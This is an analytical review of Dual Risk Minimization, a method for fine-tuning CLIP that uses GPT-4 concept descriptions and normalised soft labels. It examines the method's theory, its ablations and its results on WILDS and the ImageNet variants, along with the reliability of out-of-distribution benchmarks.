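The combined classifier uses the shape when the view is clear and the snow when it is obstructed. On the mixed travel photographs, it would be right for 91% of clear views and 70% of obstructed ones, matching the better of the two rules in each case. The result for clear views holds for any $\lambda$ above about 0.5. In the ski shops, where snow is misleading, it would still misclassify 80% of the obstructed views.

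### Descriptions and scores

With CLIP, the method has five steps:

1. A language model writes a concept description for each class.
2. The original CLIP, with its weights frozen, scores every training image against every description.
3. A normalisation step turns the scores into soft labels, which estimate $p_c$.
4. Fine-tuning uses the ordinary labels and the soft labels together.
5. At test time, the model mixes two sets of predictions.

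For the first step, the researchers asked GPT-4 to describe the visual features of each class in a short sentence, leaving out the class's function, surroundings and usual environment. For "cougar", GPT-4 returned "a large, tawny cat with a muscular build and a small head". GPT-4 wrote six sentences for each land-use class in FMoW, and the classifier uses the average of their embeddings. Descriptions for all 1,000 ImageNet classes cost less than $10.

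If $A(x, t_y)$ is the original CLIP's similarity between image $x$ and the description $t_y$ of class $y$, the score is

$$\xi(x,y) = e^{A(x,\,t_y)/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. The Hard ImageNet test motivates using descriptions here, since their similarity to an image fell much more than that of class-name prompts when the object disappeared.

Turning the scores into probabilities by dividing each one by the sum over classes, as zero-shot CLIP does, makes the labels too vague, because an image also scores fairly high against the descriptions of other classes. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.27 with its own class and 0.25 with each of the other 181 classes in iWildCam. At a temperature of 0.01, its own class would get a probability of only 4%. Training on such labels roughly halved performance on iWildCam.

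### From scores to soft labels

DRM instead compares each score with the scores of training images that belong to the class in question. Let $m_y$ and $M_y$ be the lowest and highest scores that the training images of class $y$ get against the description of that class. Equation 8 of the paper then defines the normalised score as

$$\gamma(x,y) = \frac{\xi(x,y) - m_y}{M_y - m_y}$$

Within a class, the lowest-scoring image gets 0 and the highest-scoring one gets 1. This removes any advantage a description has equally with all images, because adding a constant to all its similarities multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor and leaves $\gamma$ unchanged.

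Equation 9 gives the image's true class $y_x$ its normalised score and divides the remaining probability among the other classes in proportion to theirs:

$$\tilde p_c(y\mid x) = \begin{cases} \gamma(x,y) & \text{if } y = y_x \\[4pt] \big[1-\gamma(x,y_x)\big]\dfrac{\gamma(x,y)}{\sum_{y'\neq y_x}\gamma(x,y')} & \text{if } y \ne y_x \end{cases}$$

For example, a photograph might have a normalised score of 0.7 for its true class and 0.4 and 0.2 for two others. The true class keeps 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to divide between the other two in proportion to their scores. The second class gets $0.3 \times 0.4/0.6 = 0.2$ and the third gets $0.3 \times 0.2/0.6 = 0.1$, so the soft label is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

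A model that predicts these probabilities has a loss of 0.80 on this image, while one that gives the true class 98% and the others 1% each has a loss of 1.40. The soft label therefore discourages near-certainty when the defining features are only partly visible.

The formulas give the highest-scoring image in each class a soft label with probability 1 on the true class, as intended, but they also give the lowest-scoring image probability 0 on its true class. An ideal core-feature classifier would be unsure about a half-hidden animal, but it would not rule out the correct species. If a class has only one training image, the maximum and minimum scores are equal, so the fraction is undefined.

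The labels also depend heavily on the temperature, and the paper does not state the value used in equation 8. If the similarity between a class's training images and its description ranges from 0.20 to 0.32, an image at 0.28 has a $\gamma$ of 0.65 at a temperature of 1 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.01.

A more serious problem is that, for the other classes, equation 8 compares an image with a range set by images of a different class, so $\gamma$ can fall below 0 or rise above 1. This seems most likely for rare classes, where a few images set a narrow range. The table shows the results of equation 9 for different scores on the other two classes, with the true-class score fixed at 0.7.

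| Normalised scores of the other classes | Soft label |
|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| 0.4 and −0.1 | 0.7, 0.4, −0.1 |
| −0.1 and −0.2 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 |

The second row contains a negative probability, so the training loss would fall without limit as the model's predicted probability for that class approached zero. In the third row, the signs cancel, so the label looks valid, but the less similar class gets the larger share.

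Setting negative scores to zero would fix both cases, as long as at least one other class had a positive score. The README in the *Dual Risk Minimization* code repository lists trained models and evaluation scripts but gives no instructions for making soft labels, so it doesn't show whether the released code sets negative scores to zero.

### Training and prediction

Fine-tuning trains two classifiers that share the same image and text encoders. One uses default prompts such as "an image of [class name]" and learns from the ordinary labels. The other uses the concept descriptions and learns from the soft labels. With $N$ training images, the loss is

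$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[-\log \hat p_\theta^{\,\mathrm{df}}(y_i\mid x_i) \;-\; \lambda\sum_{y}\tilde p_c(y\mid x_i)\,\log \hat p_\theta^{\,\mathrm{cd}}(y\mid x_i)\Big]$$

where df stands for default prompts and cd for concept descriptions. In the main experiments, FLYP's contrastive loss takes the place of the first term, so DRM with $\lambda = 0$ is exactly FLYP.

The method uses two sets of text to keep the training signals separate. Ordinary labels mark every image of a cougar as fully a cougar, whether or not its head is visible. The researchers argue that training the description classifier on these labels would weaken the link between the descriptions and the core features. The separation is only partial, because both losses update the same encoders.

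The soft labels require the true class, so they are not available for new images. At test time, DRM mixes the predictions of the two trained classifiers:

$$\hat p_\theta^{\,\mathrm{dual}}(y\mid x) = \beta\,\hat p_\theta^{\,\mathrm{df}}(y\mid x) + (1-\beta)\,\hat p_\theta^{\,\mathrm{cd}}(y\mid x), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 3$, the default prompts get 25% of the weight and the descriptions get 75%. The paper's reason for this $\beta$ is consistency with the training objective. This $\beta$ gives the same weights as the single-classifier solution above, so the mixture approximates what one unrestricted classifier would predict. The match is not exact because the contrastive loss is not a plain cross-entropy and neither classifier fits its labels perfectly.

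Dual risk minimisation adds a modest amount of computing time. Making soft labels for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes less than three minutes. With CLIP ViT-L/14, one pass through the training data takes about 58 minutes, compared with 48 for FLYP.

### Does the duality proof apply to a neural network?

The proof of Theorem 1 relies on convexity. The cross-entropy loss is convex in the predicted probabilities, so averaging two sets of predictions never gives a loss above the average of their losses. Taking the maximum over domains preserves convexity. Strong duality then follows from Slater's condition, which requires some model to stay strictly within the limit.

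But training can change the predictions only by adjusting the network's weights, and the average of two networks' predictions is generally not the output of any single network of the same design. *Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning* (2023) points out that neural networks usually make such problems non-convex, and duality is much harder to establish for non-convex problems.

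Suppose we add a third model to the camera example, with an average loss of 0.30 and a worst loss of 0.95. With $\alpha = 1$, this model is the solution to the constrained problem because it meets the limit and has a lower average loss than the markings model. But no value of $\lambda$ selects it, because its weighted sum is lower than the markings model's only when $\lambda$ is less than 0.018, and lower than the background model's only when $\lambda$ is more than 0.109.

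This case could not arise if averaging predictions were possible. Weighting the background model 54% and the markings model 46% would give an average loss of 0.27 or less and a worst loss below 1, which is better than the third model.

Other work suggests that this difficulty shrinks as networks become more flexible. In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021), Chamon, Paternain and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the two problems have equal values if training can choose freely among functions. Restricting the choice to a family such as neural networks adds a gap, which they bound. *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming* (2022) removes the gap for sufficiently expressive model families. *Dual Risk Minimization* does not show that fine-tuned CLIP meets the conditions of either result.

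This flaw matters little in practice. Even without convexity, if a model minimises the weighted sum, no model with an equal or lower worst-case risk can have a lower average risk, because its sum would also be lower. Minimising the weighted sum may miss some solutions of the constrained problem, but every model it finds is a solution for some $\alpha$.

### Does the stand-in track the worst-case risk?

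The larger gap is in replacing the worst-case risk with $R_s^c$. The paper justifies this step informally and gives no inequality relating the two quantities.

Even a perfect core-feature classifier can have a worst-case risk much higher than the stand-in. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) explains that this worst case depends on the images whose core features are hardest to classify, because a new domain may contain mostly those images. In the ski example, the shape-only classifier has an expected loss of 0.30 on clear views and 0.69 on obstructed ones. If 90% of the training photographs are clear, the stand-in is 0.34, but the risk in a domain with only obstructed views is 0.69, about twice as high.

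For training, it would be enough for the two quantities to be lowest for the same model, even if they differ in size. Whether they are lowest for the same model depends on which domains are possible. Suppose the only domains are the training photographs and the travel photographs. For obstructed views, predicting from snow is then right at least 70% of the time and guessing is right 50% of the time, so the rule with the best worst-case accuracy uses snow. Ignoring snow is better only if places like the ski shops are also possible.

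Theorists have worked out conditions under which ignoring such cues is optimal in the worst case. A central condition in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) is that every classifier fitted to a domain where the cue is associated with the label does worse in some other domain than guessing from the class frequencies. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) studies predictors whose output does not change when an irrelevant factor does. The best such predictor is worst-case optimal if the association is purely spurious and a further overlap condition holds, but not in general. An association is purely spurious if the parts of the input unaffected by the irrelevant factor contain everything useful about the label once that factor is known. DRM's assumption that the domains are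 diverse serves a similar purpose but is much less precise.

The stand-in also uses only training images, so a low value does not prove that a model relies on core features. Suppose the task has two species, and each habitat in the training photographs contains only one of them. The soft labels give the true species a probability of 0.9 in half of the photographs and 0.7 in the rest. A model that uses only the habitat and always gives the true species a probability of 0.8 has a loss just 0.03 above the lowest possible. The paper assumes that the training images are "fairly diverse", which would rule out such a case, but does not test whether they are diverse enough.

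In practice, fine-tuning starts from a CLIP model whose similarity scores between images and descriptions already depend strongly on the object. The soft labels come from that same model, so the second term mostly preserves this dependence. *Dual Risk Minimization* compares the term to self-distillation aimed at core features, which is easier to defend than a claim that the method guarantees anything about worst-case risk.

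### Classes that are hard to describe or recognise

The soft labels are useful only if each class has visible defining features, the language model describes them correctly, and CLIP responds to them. GPT-4 produced inaccurate descriptions for eye diseases and breast tissue, and the researchers did not check every description they used. Weaker language models made mistakes even with animals. The smallest Llama-3 model gave the waterbuck and the white-lipped peccary the wrong colour, and one description from GPT-3.5 mentioned a bird's call, which a photo cannot show.

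GPT-4 gave consistent descriptions when the request was repeated. Over three sets of descriptions for iWildCam, the similarity between images and descriptions had an average standard deviation of 0.006, compared with a mean of 0.266. But the descriptions could still be wrong, because GPT-4 could repeat the same error each time.

Some classes do not fit the scheme well. Land-use classes are defined partly by purpose, so it is unclear which visible features count as core. The FMoW prompt instructed GPT-4 to leave out the surrounding area, but GPT-4 still wrote in one sentence for "road bridge" that its ends join road networks. The largest class in iWildCam, "empty", is defined by the absence of an animal, which leaves only the background to describe.

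The method is also limited by how well CLIP recognises the classes, and its very low zero-shot scores on iWildCam show that it recognises species poorly. Equation 9 reduces the effect of these errors by taking the true class from the ordinary label, so CLIP only has to rank the images of that class by how well they match the class description. However, the split among the wrong classes still depends on CLIP. If CLIP does not respond to a species' markings, the ranking may instead reflect how large or well lit the animal is, and fine-tuning will then preserve CLIP's response to size or lighting.

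## What did dual risk minimisation gain on WILDS and ImageNet, and where did the gains come from?

DRM's out-of-distribution (OOD) score was about 1 to 8 points higher than FLYP's on every dataset and CLIP model its developers tested, counting the five ImageNet variants as one average. The largest gains were on iWildCam. In the one setting they analysed in detail, slightly more than half the gain came from soft labels based on class descriptions. The rest came from adding a second classifier, which helped even when trained on ordinary labels. The experiments do not show that DRM works by lowering the worst-case risk.

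### DRM against FLYP

FLYP is the natural baseline because it is DRM without the second loss term. *Dual Risk Minimization* reports the in-distribution (ID) / OOD scores in the table, using the usual metric for each dataset. The last two columns give results after averaging the fine-tuned weights with CLIP's original weights, using the mixing coefficient that did best on ID validation data.

| Dataset | CLIP model | FLYP | DRM | FLYP, averaged | DRM, averaged |
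|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 82.6 / 60.2 | 82.0 / 63.2 | 82.9 / 63.2 | 82.4 / 64.0 |
| ImageNet | ViT-L/14 | 84.6 / 73.4 | 85.0 / 75.5 | 85.1 / 75.1 | 86.2 / 76.2 |
| ImageNet | ViT-L/14@336 | 85.4 / 75.0 | 85.9 / 76.0 | 86.1 / 75.9 | 87.4 / 77.1 |
| iWildCam | ViT-B/16 | 52.2 / 35.6 | 54.1 / 40.0 | 52.5 / 37.1 | 55.3 / 41.4 |
| iWildCam | ViT-L/14 | 56.0 / 41.9 | 61.8 / 49.2 | 57.2 / 42.1 | 61.6 / 49.8 |
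| iWildCam | ViT-L/14@336 | 58.7 / 45.4 | 62.8 / 51.4 | 60.5 / 47.1 | 62.5 / 51.8 |
| FMoW | ViT-B/16 | 68.6 / 41.3 | 68.7 / 45.9 | 68.9 / 42.0 | 68.7 / 46.1 |
| FMoW | ViT-L/14 | 71.2 / 48.2 | 70.9 / 51.3 | 72.0 / 49.1 | 71.4 / 51.3 |
| FMoW | ViT-L/14@336 | 72.5 / 50.5 | 73.8 / 52.5 | 72.6 / 50.7 | 73.8 / 53.1 |

The 95% confidence intervals for FLYP and DRM over five runs do not overlap in any OOD comparison, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs.

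The paper's headline gains for ViT-L/14@336, with averaging applied to both DRM and the baseline, are from 75.9 to 77.1 on ImageNet's variants, 47.1 to 51.8 on iWildCam and 50.7 to 53.1 on FMoW. Averaging does not inflate these gains much. Without it, DRM scores 76.0, 51.4 and 52.5, at least as high as FLYP with averaging.

The researchers also claim a relative OOD improvement of more than 5% on this model. The improvement is 10% on iWildCam, but just under 5% on FMoW and only 1.6% on ImageNet. The reported FMoW baseline also varies slightly, from 50.6 in the text to 50.7 in the results table and 51.0 in the conference abstract of *Dual Risk Minimization*.

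### ImageNet: most of the gain comes from two variants

With ViT-B/16, DRM raised average OOD accuracy on ImageNet's variants by 3 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 82.6% to 82.0%. The gain varied widely across the five test sets, as these accuracies (in percent) show.

| Test set | Zero-shot | FLYP | DRM | FLYP, averaged | DRM, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 73.5 | 73.9 |
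| ImageNet-R | 77.7 | 71.4 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.0 | 48.1 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 49.6 | 52.5 | 52.3 | 52.8 |
| ObjectNet | 55.4 | 58.7 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 59.7 |

Nearly four fifths of the gain comes from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-R, FLYP's accuracy was 6.3 points below the original CLIP's, and DRM recovered that loss. On ObjectNet, DRM gained nothing, and with averaging it was 1.1 points worse than FLYP. ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes, so a method that favours the object over its background should, if anything, do well there.

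Weight averaging alone gives FLYP the same OOD average as DRM (63.2%) and ImageNet accuracy 0.9 points higher than DRM's. Averaging is the simpler choice for fine-tuning ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, since it needs no class descriptions or changes to training. Adding DRM to it raises the OOD average by 0.8 points but lowers ID accuracy by half a point. The case for DRM is much stronger on iWildCam, where averaging raised the OOD score of FLYP with ViT-L/14 only from 41.9 to 42.1.

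DRM did not lower ID accuracy on ImageNet with the two larger models, but the FLYP baseline there may be weak. *StarFT* reports 86.2% on ImageNet for FLYP with ViT-L/14, which is higher than both the 84.6% for FLYP and the 85.0% for DRM in the table above. Batch size may be part of the reason, since the DRM experiments used batches of 256 images, while Goyal and colleagues used 512 and found that halving the batch size lowered FLYP's OOD accuracy by about one point. The ViT-B/16 baseline does not have this problem, since its scores match those that Goyal and colleagues published.

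### New countries and a network without CLIP's features

The researchers also tested ViT-B/16 on two datasets whose test images come from countries absent from the training data. In Dollar Street-DA, the training images come from North America and Europe and the test images from other continents. GeoYFCC-DA has a similar design. OOD accuracy rose from 71.8% with FLYP to 73.9% with DRM on Dollar Street-DA, and from 58.0% to 62.5% on GeoYFCC-DA. When both methods used weight averaging, the gains were almost the same (2.0 and 4.3 points). ID accuracy fell by 1 point on Dollar Street-DA and rose by 0.8 on GeoYFCC-DA.

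Another test replaced CLIP with a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. This network has no text encoder, so the researchers gave it two ordinary classification heads. One head learned from the iWildCam labels and the other from soft labels that CLIP ViT-L/14 produced.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 51.6 | 33.7 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 50.5 | 36.4 |
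| Linear probing, then fine-tuning, with DRM | 51.0 | 39.1 |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, where DRM adds 2.7 OOD points. Preserving CLIP's features cannot explain this gain, because the ResNet-50 never had them. It must have learned something useful from the soft labels, which came from a much larger model that the other two versions had no access to. The researchers did not include a version that learned from CLIP's soft labels for default prompts, so the results don't show whether the descriptions mattered.

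### Taking the iWildCam gain apart

With ViT-L/14 on iWildCam, DRM raised the OOD score by 7.3 points, from 41.9 to 49.2. The researchers ran their ablations in this setting, changing one part of the method at a time.

| Version | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| FLYP with default prompts | 56.0 | 41.9 |
| FLYP with concept descriptions instead | 56.9 | 43.4 |
| Soft labels only, one classifier with concept descriptions | 51.7 | 46.3 |
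| Two classifiers, the second trained on ordinary labels | 57.3 | 45.1 |
| Two classifiers, the second trained on soft labels from default prompts | 54.4 | 45.1 |
| Two classifiers, the second trained on unnormalised soft labels | 32.1 | 24.2 |
| FLYP and the soft-label model trained separately, predictions mixed | 59.7 | 45.7 |
| DRM | 61.8 | 49.2 |

The most informative control is the version with ordinary labels, which keeps both classifiers, both sets of text and the mixing of predictions, but trains the second classifier on the same one-hot labels as the first. These labels give the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, so they don't reflect how clearly an image shows the core features. This version still reached 45.1, so 3.2 of the 7.3 points do not depend on the soft labels. Some of those 3.2 points probably come from the descriptions, since using them in FLYP gained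 1.5 points.

Switching the second classifier to DRM's soft labels added the other 4.1 points. It also raised the ID score by 4.5 points, so the soft labels improved the classifier in general, not just on new cameras.

Soft labels based on default prompts gave no OOD gain over ordinary labels and lowered the ID score by 2.9 points. These scores are identical to another version's and may be a copying error. If they are correct, softness alone does not help, and the text used to produce the labels matters. Comparing the description-based soft labels with ordinary labels is a safer way to judge them. No version used equally soft labels that were unrelated to what each image shows, so the results cannot separate the effect of the descriptions from that of discouraging overconfidence.

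The model scored 17.7 points below FLYP with unnormalised soft labels, the raw class probabilities from the original CLIP. DRM's gain therefore depends on the normalisation step, which also adds the true class from the annotators' labels.

Mixing the two classifiers' predictions also helped, scoring higher than either classifier alone both ID and OOD. After DRM training, the default prompts alone scored 60.4 ID and 45.1 OOD, and the descriptions alone scored 54.8 and 47.2. An ordinary ensemble, which mixes the predictions of two separately trained models, gave 3.7 of DRM's 5.8-point ID gain and 3.8 of its 7.3-point OOD gain. Training the two classifiers together provided the rest. Averaging the weights of the separate models did slightly worse than mixing their predictions, at 57.5 ID and 44.7 OOD.

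DRM's OOD score also varied with the base method, from 43.9 with standard fine-tuning to 46.3 with linear probing then fine-tuning and 49.2 with FLYP. The researchers point out that DRM with standard fine-tuning still scores higher than FLYP alone (41.9), although its ID score is 1.6 points lower. They do not report scores for standard fine-tuning or linear probing then fine-tuning without DRM on this model, so DRM's gain over each is unknown.

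### Is it the worst-case risk that falls?

The versions with a single classifier and concept descriptions best support this reading. Replacing FLYP's loss on ordinary labels with the soft-label loss raised the OOD score from 43.4 to 46.3 and lowered the ID score from 56.9 to 51.7. A method that gives up average performance for robustness should produce this pattern, but so should any method that keeps the model close to the original CLIP. A strong L2-SP penalty, which doesn't target worst-case risk or core features, produced the same pattern on ImageNet.

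The full method does not show this trade-off on iWildCam. With ViT-L/14, the ID score rose by 5.8 points and the OOD score by 7.3, so the gap between them narrowed only from 14.1 to 12.6. The researchers attribute the ID gain to less overfitting. When they raised λ, the weight on the second term, from 1 to 3, training accuracy fell from 88.3% to 87.4% and validation accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.4%. A regulariser that improves the classifier everywhere would explain most of these results without reference to the worst case.

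Only FMoW's OOD score is a worst-group measure. The others average over species on iWildCam, over five test sets on ImageNet, and over images on the two datasets of new countries. Macro F1 on iWildCam could rise because the model recognises rare species better at typical cameras, even if it does no better at the hardest camera. Eastwood and colleagues measured the loss at each of the 48 new cameras, and doing the same for DRM would test the claim directly. *Dual Risk Minimization* reports no scores for individual cameras.

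The FMoW results fit the worst-case account better. Without weight averaging, accuracy in the worst region rose by 4.6, 3.1 and 2.0 points on the three models, while ID accuracy changed by +0.1, −0.3 and +1.3. The improvement is therefore mostly specific to the shifted data. But the paper does not give OOD accuracy for the other regions, so DRM may have helped all of them equally. It also has no FMoW ablations to show whether the soft labels were responsible. Simpler methods can also raise worst-region accuracy. With ViT-B/16, linear probing then fine-tuning, combined with weight averaging, reached 42.4, compared with 39.2 for standard fine-tuning.

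Whether DRM lowers the worst-case risk therefore remains mostly untested.

### Sensitivity to λ and to the language model

DRM's results do not depend on a precise value of λ. The table gives ID / OOD scores without weight averaging.

| λ | iWildCam, ViT-L/14 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (FLYP) | 56.0 / 41.9 | 82.6 / 60.2 |
| 1 | 59.1 / 47.3 | 81.5 / 62.5 |
| 2 | 60.0 / 48.1 | 81.8 / 63.1 |
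| 3 | 61.8 / 49.2 | 82.0 / 63.2 |
| 4 | 60.9 / 48.6 | 81.9 / 63.4 |
| 5 | 60.1 / 48.5 | 81.7 / 63.3 |

Even the worst of the five settings gives 5.4 of the 7.3 points on iWildCam and 2.3 of a possible 3.2 on ImageNet. By default, λ also sets how much each classifier contributes to the final prediction, so the table doesn't separate λ's effect on training from its effect on prediction.

Choosing λ by ID validation performance works well on iWildCam, where ID and OOD scores both peak at λ = 3. On ImageNet, every setting from 1 to 5 has lower ID accuracy than FLYP, so a search that included λ = 0 would probably have selected plain FLYP. Using DRM on ImageNet therefore requires deciding beforehand to accept some loss of ID accuracy.

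Using descriptions at all matters more than which language model writes them. On iWildCam, the OOD score was 38.7 with descriptions from GPT-3.5, 40.0 with GPT-4, and 39.2, 39.9 and 40.5 with Llama-3 models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, compared with 35.6 for FLYP. These results are almost certainly for ViT-B/16, although the caption says ViT-L/14, because the FLYP and GPT-4 scores are identical to those for ViT-B/16 in the main results.

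The smallest Llama model got some animals' colours wrong, yet its descriptions still produced a gain of 3.6 points, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4's. This suggests that much of the gain does not depend on accurate descriptions. The ablation agrees, since ordinary labels gave nearly half of the improvement. Swapping descriptions between species would show how much accuracy matters.

### Later methods and the best scores so far

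No one appears to have published an independent replication of DRM. The code repository for *Dual Risk Minimization* includes fine-tuned models whose listed scores are within 0.6 points of the paper's. Anyone can use these models to check the evaluation, but they would have to retrain them to test the method.

Later papers on robust fine-tuning mostly compare their methods with FLYP and other older ones. *StarFT* omits DRM from its ImageNet comparison, and *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* omits it from both its ImageNet and WILDS comparisons. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists eight earlier methods, but not DRM. It reports 83.3% on ImageNet and an OOD gain of 0.9% over the previous best method in its comparison, measured on four ImageNet variants that include ObjectNet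 but not V2.

We can still compare ViT-B/16 results indirectly, because FLYP scores are similar across papers. The table gives ID / OOD scores without weight averaging. The ImageNet averages leave out ObjectNet.

| Method | ImageNet | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP, in the DRM paper | 82.6 / 60.5 | 52.2 / 35.6 | 68.6 / 41.3 |
| FLYP, in the SAE-FT paper | 82.6 / 60.6 | 48.5 / 36.6 | 68.6 / 40.1 |
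| StarFT | 82.9 / 64.4 | 50.1 / 37.1 | 68.4 / 41.0 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 / 64.6 | 49.6 / 38.1 | 69.2 / 42.8 |
| DRM | 82.0 / 64.3 | 54.1 / 40.0 | 68.7 / 45.9 |

On ImageNet, the three newer methods perform about equally under distribution shift, and DRM has the lowest ID accuracy. On the WILDS datasets, DRM leads by 1.9 and 3.1 OOD points. The iWildCam lead is uncertain because SAE-FT's score has a standard deviation of 1.6 between runs.

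Other baselines differ far more between papers. CaRot, the self-distillation method of Oh and colleagues, scores 34.3 on iWildCam and 39.8 on FMoW in the DRM paper, but 29.2 and 26.8 in the SAE-FT paper. The 13-point difference on FMoW is almost three times DRM's gain over FLYP. *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, a study of these two datasets, likewise found that minor changes to training settings could improve the baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW.

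The results of Yuan and colleagues are even harder to compare with DRM's. Their function-space method scored 39.3 on iWildCam with ViT-B/16, close to DRM's 40.0, but in their appendix they label the WILDS scores as top-1 accuracy, not macro F1 or worst-region accuracy. They also describe an iWildCam test set with 91 held-out cameras, whereas the standard OOD test set has 48.

Of these methods, DRM with weight averaging on ViT-L/14@336 scores highest on the standard metrics, with 51.8 on iWildCam and 53.1 on FMoW. It is uncertain whether these are still the best scores anywhere in 2026. The DRM paper's comparisons leave out AutoFT, for example, which uses a small OOD validation set to search for a fine-tuning loss.

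## How far can the benchmark gains be trusted?

A higher out-of-distribution (OOD) score on ImageNet's variants is good evidence that a method keeps more of what CLIP learned in pre-training. It is weaker evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar kinds of images, because web-scale pre-training data already contain many sketches, paintings and cartoons. The size of a gain also depends on how the researchers chose their settings and whether they applied the same extra techniques, such as weight averaging, to the baseline. *TRACER* (2026) still describes fine-tuning on ImageNet and testing on the five variants as standard practice, so these problems affect new methods too.

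### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP differed from earlier image models in its training data, its use of captions and its loss, and any of these could have made it robust. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested them separately. They matched 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs to their original titles, descriptions and tags on Flickr. They trained one ResNet-50 on these captions with CLIP's contrastive loss and another on the ordinary class labels. On a plot of OOD against ID accuracy, both fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

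A second experiment used CLIP's kind of data, 14.8 million captioned Flickr photographs, but removed most of the language. The researchers pre-trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% out of distribution, while CLIP trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the distribution of its training data.

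This result may mean that varied data teaches features that carry over to new kinds of image, or only that the data includes the kinds of image in the tests.

### Removing similar images, then whole styles

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined the second reading using the public LAION-400M dataset. They found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

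To correct for such overlap, they found the ImageNet training image most similar to each test image, then removed every LAION image that was even more similar to that test image. They measured similarity with CLIP embeddings and trained CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on the remaining images. For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the roughly 14% expected of an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy. The same procedure for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. It made almost no difference for V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

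However, the pruned data still contained millions of other drawings. A model can learn what sketches look like from a sketch of a cat and use that to recognise a sketch of a dog. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural images, mostly photographs, from renditions such as drawings and paintings. They found that at least 6.4% of the images in the 2023 study's most heavily pruned dataset were renditions.

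They then trained CLIP ViT-B/32 on three sets of 57 million images and cleaned the test sets in the same way. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

| Training images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Accuracy on renditions was less than half as high when the training set contained none. The first training set also lacked ambiguous images, such as collages, but adding only renditions restored the accuracy (middle row), so the lack of ambiguous images doesn't explain the drop. Accuracy fell by about the same proportion for training sets from 4 to 57 million images, so it probably would at larger scales too.

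The two studies are compatible, because near-copies of the test images explain little of CLIP's accuracy on renditions, while exposure to the style explains much of it. The model trained only on natural images had as much effective robustness on V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet as models trained on ordinary LAION data, so exposure to renditions does not explain CLIP's advantage on those test sets.

A gain on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch after fine-tuning therefore mostly measures how well the model retains styles it has already seen. For example, DRM with ViT-B/16 recovered the accuracy that FLYP had lost on ImageNet-R, which is useful but does not show that DRM helps with a new style. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch together account for more than 60% of DRM's average gain over FLYP on the five variants.

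These experiments used LAION because OpenAI's training data are private. Outsiders therefore cannot run the same check on OpenAI's CLIP models, which most fine-tuning papers use. On iWildCam and FMoW, zero-shot CLIP scores so low that exposure during pre-training is unlikely to explain much of the accuracy after fine-tuning.

One response is to build tests that even web-scale data do not cover. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) distorts ImageNet photographs in six artificial ways, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures. The scores of nine models pre-trained on the same two billion images varied much more on LAION-C than on older OOD tests, with a standard deviation of about 27 points compared with 10. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, so at least some models generalise to distortions they have probably never seen. But these shifts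 are synthetic, so the result may not carry over to natural ones.

### Choosing settings without seeing the test

Every fine-tuning method has settings, such as the learning rate, the stopping point and the strength of a penalty. The fair protocol is to choose them on held-out ID images and use the OOD data only for the final test. This gives every method the same information, which a user would also have before the shift happens. Goyal and colleagues chose the learning rate, weight decay and stopping point this way. Singh and colleagues did the same, but acknowledged that the best checkpoint on ID data may not be the best under shift.

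Choosing settings on the OOD test data inflates the results in two ways. The first is chance. Suppose one method has 5 settings and another has 50, every setting has a true OOD accuracy of 60%, and measured scores vary around it with a standard deviation of one point. The best measured score will average about 61.2% for the first method and 62.2% for the second, so the second will appear about a point better even though the two are equally accurate.

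The second is that some settings do suit a particular shift, but a user couldn't identify them without data from that shift. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, choosing settings on OOD data raised the score of standard fine-tuning by 2.0 points and that of linear probing by 0.9. In DomainBed, choosing settings this way moved invariant risk minimisation from just behind ERM to just ahead of it.

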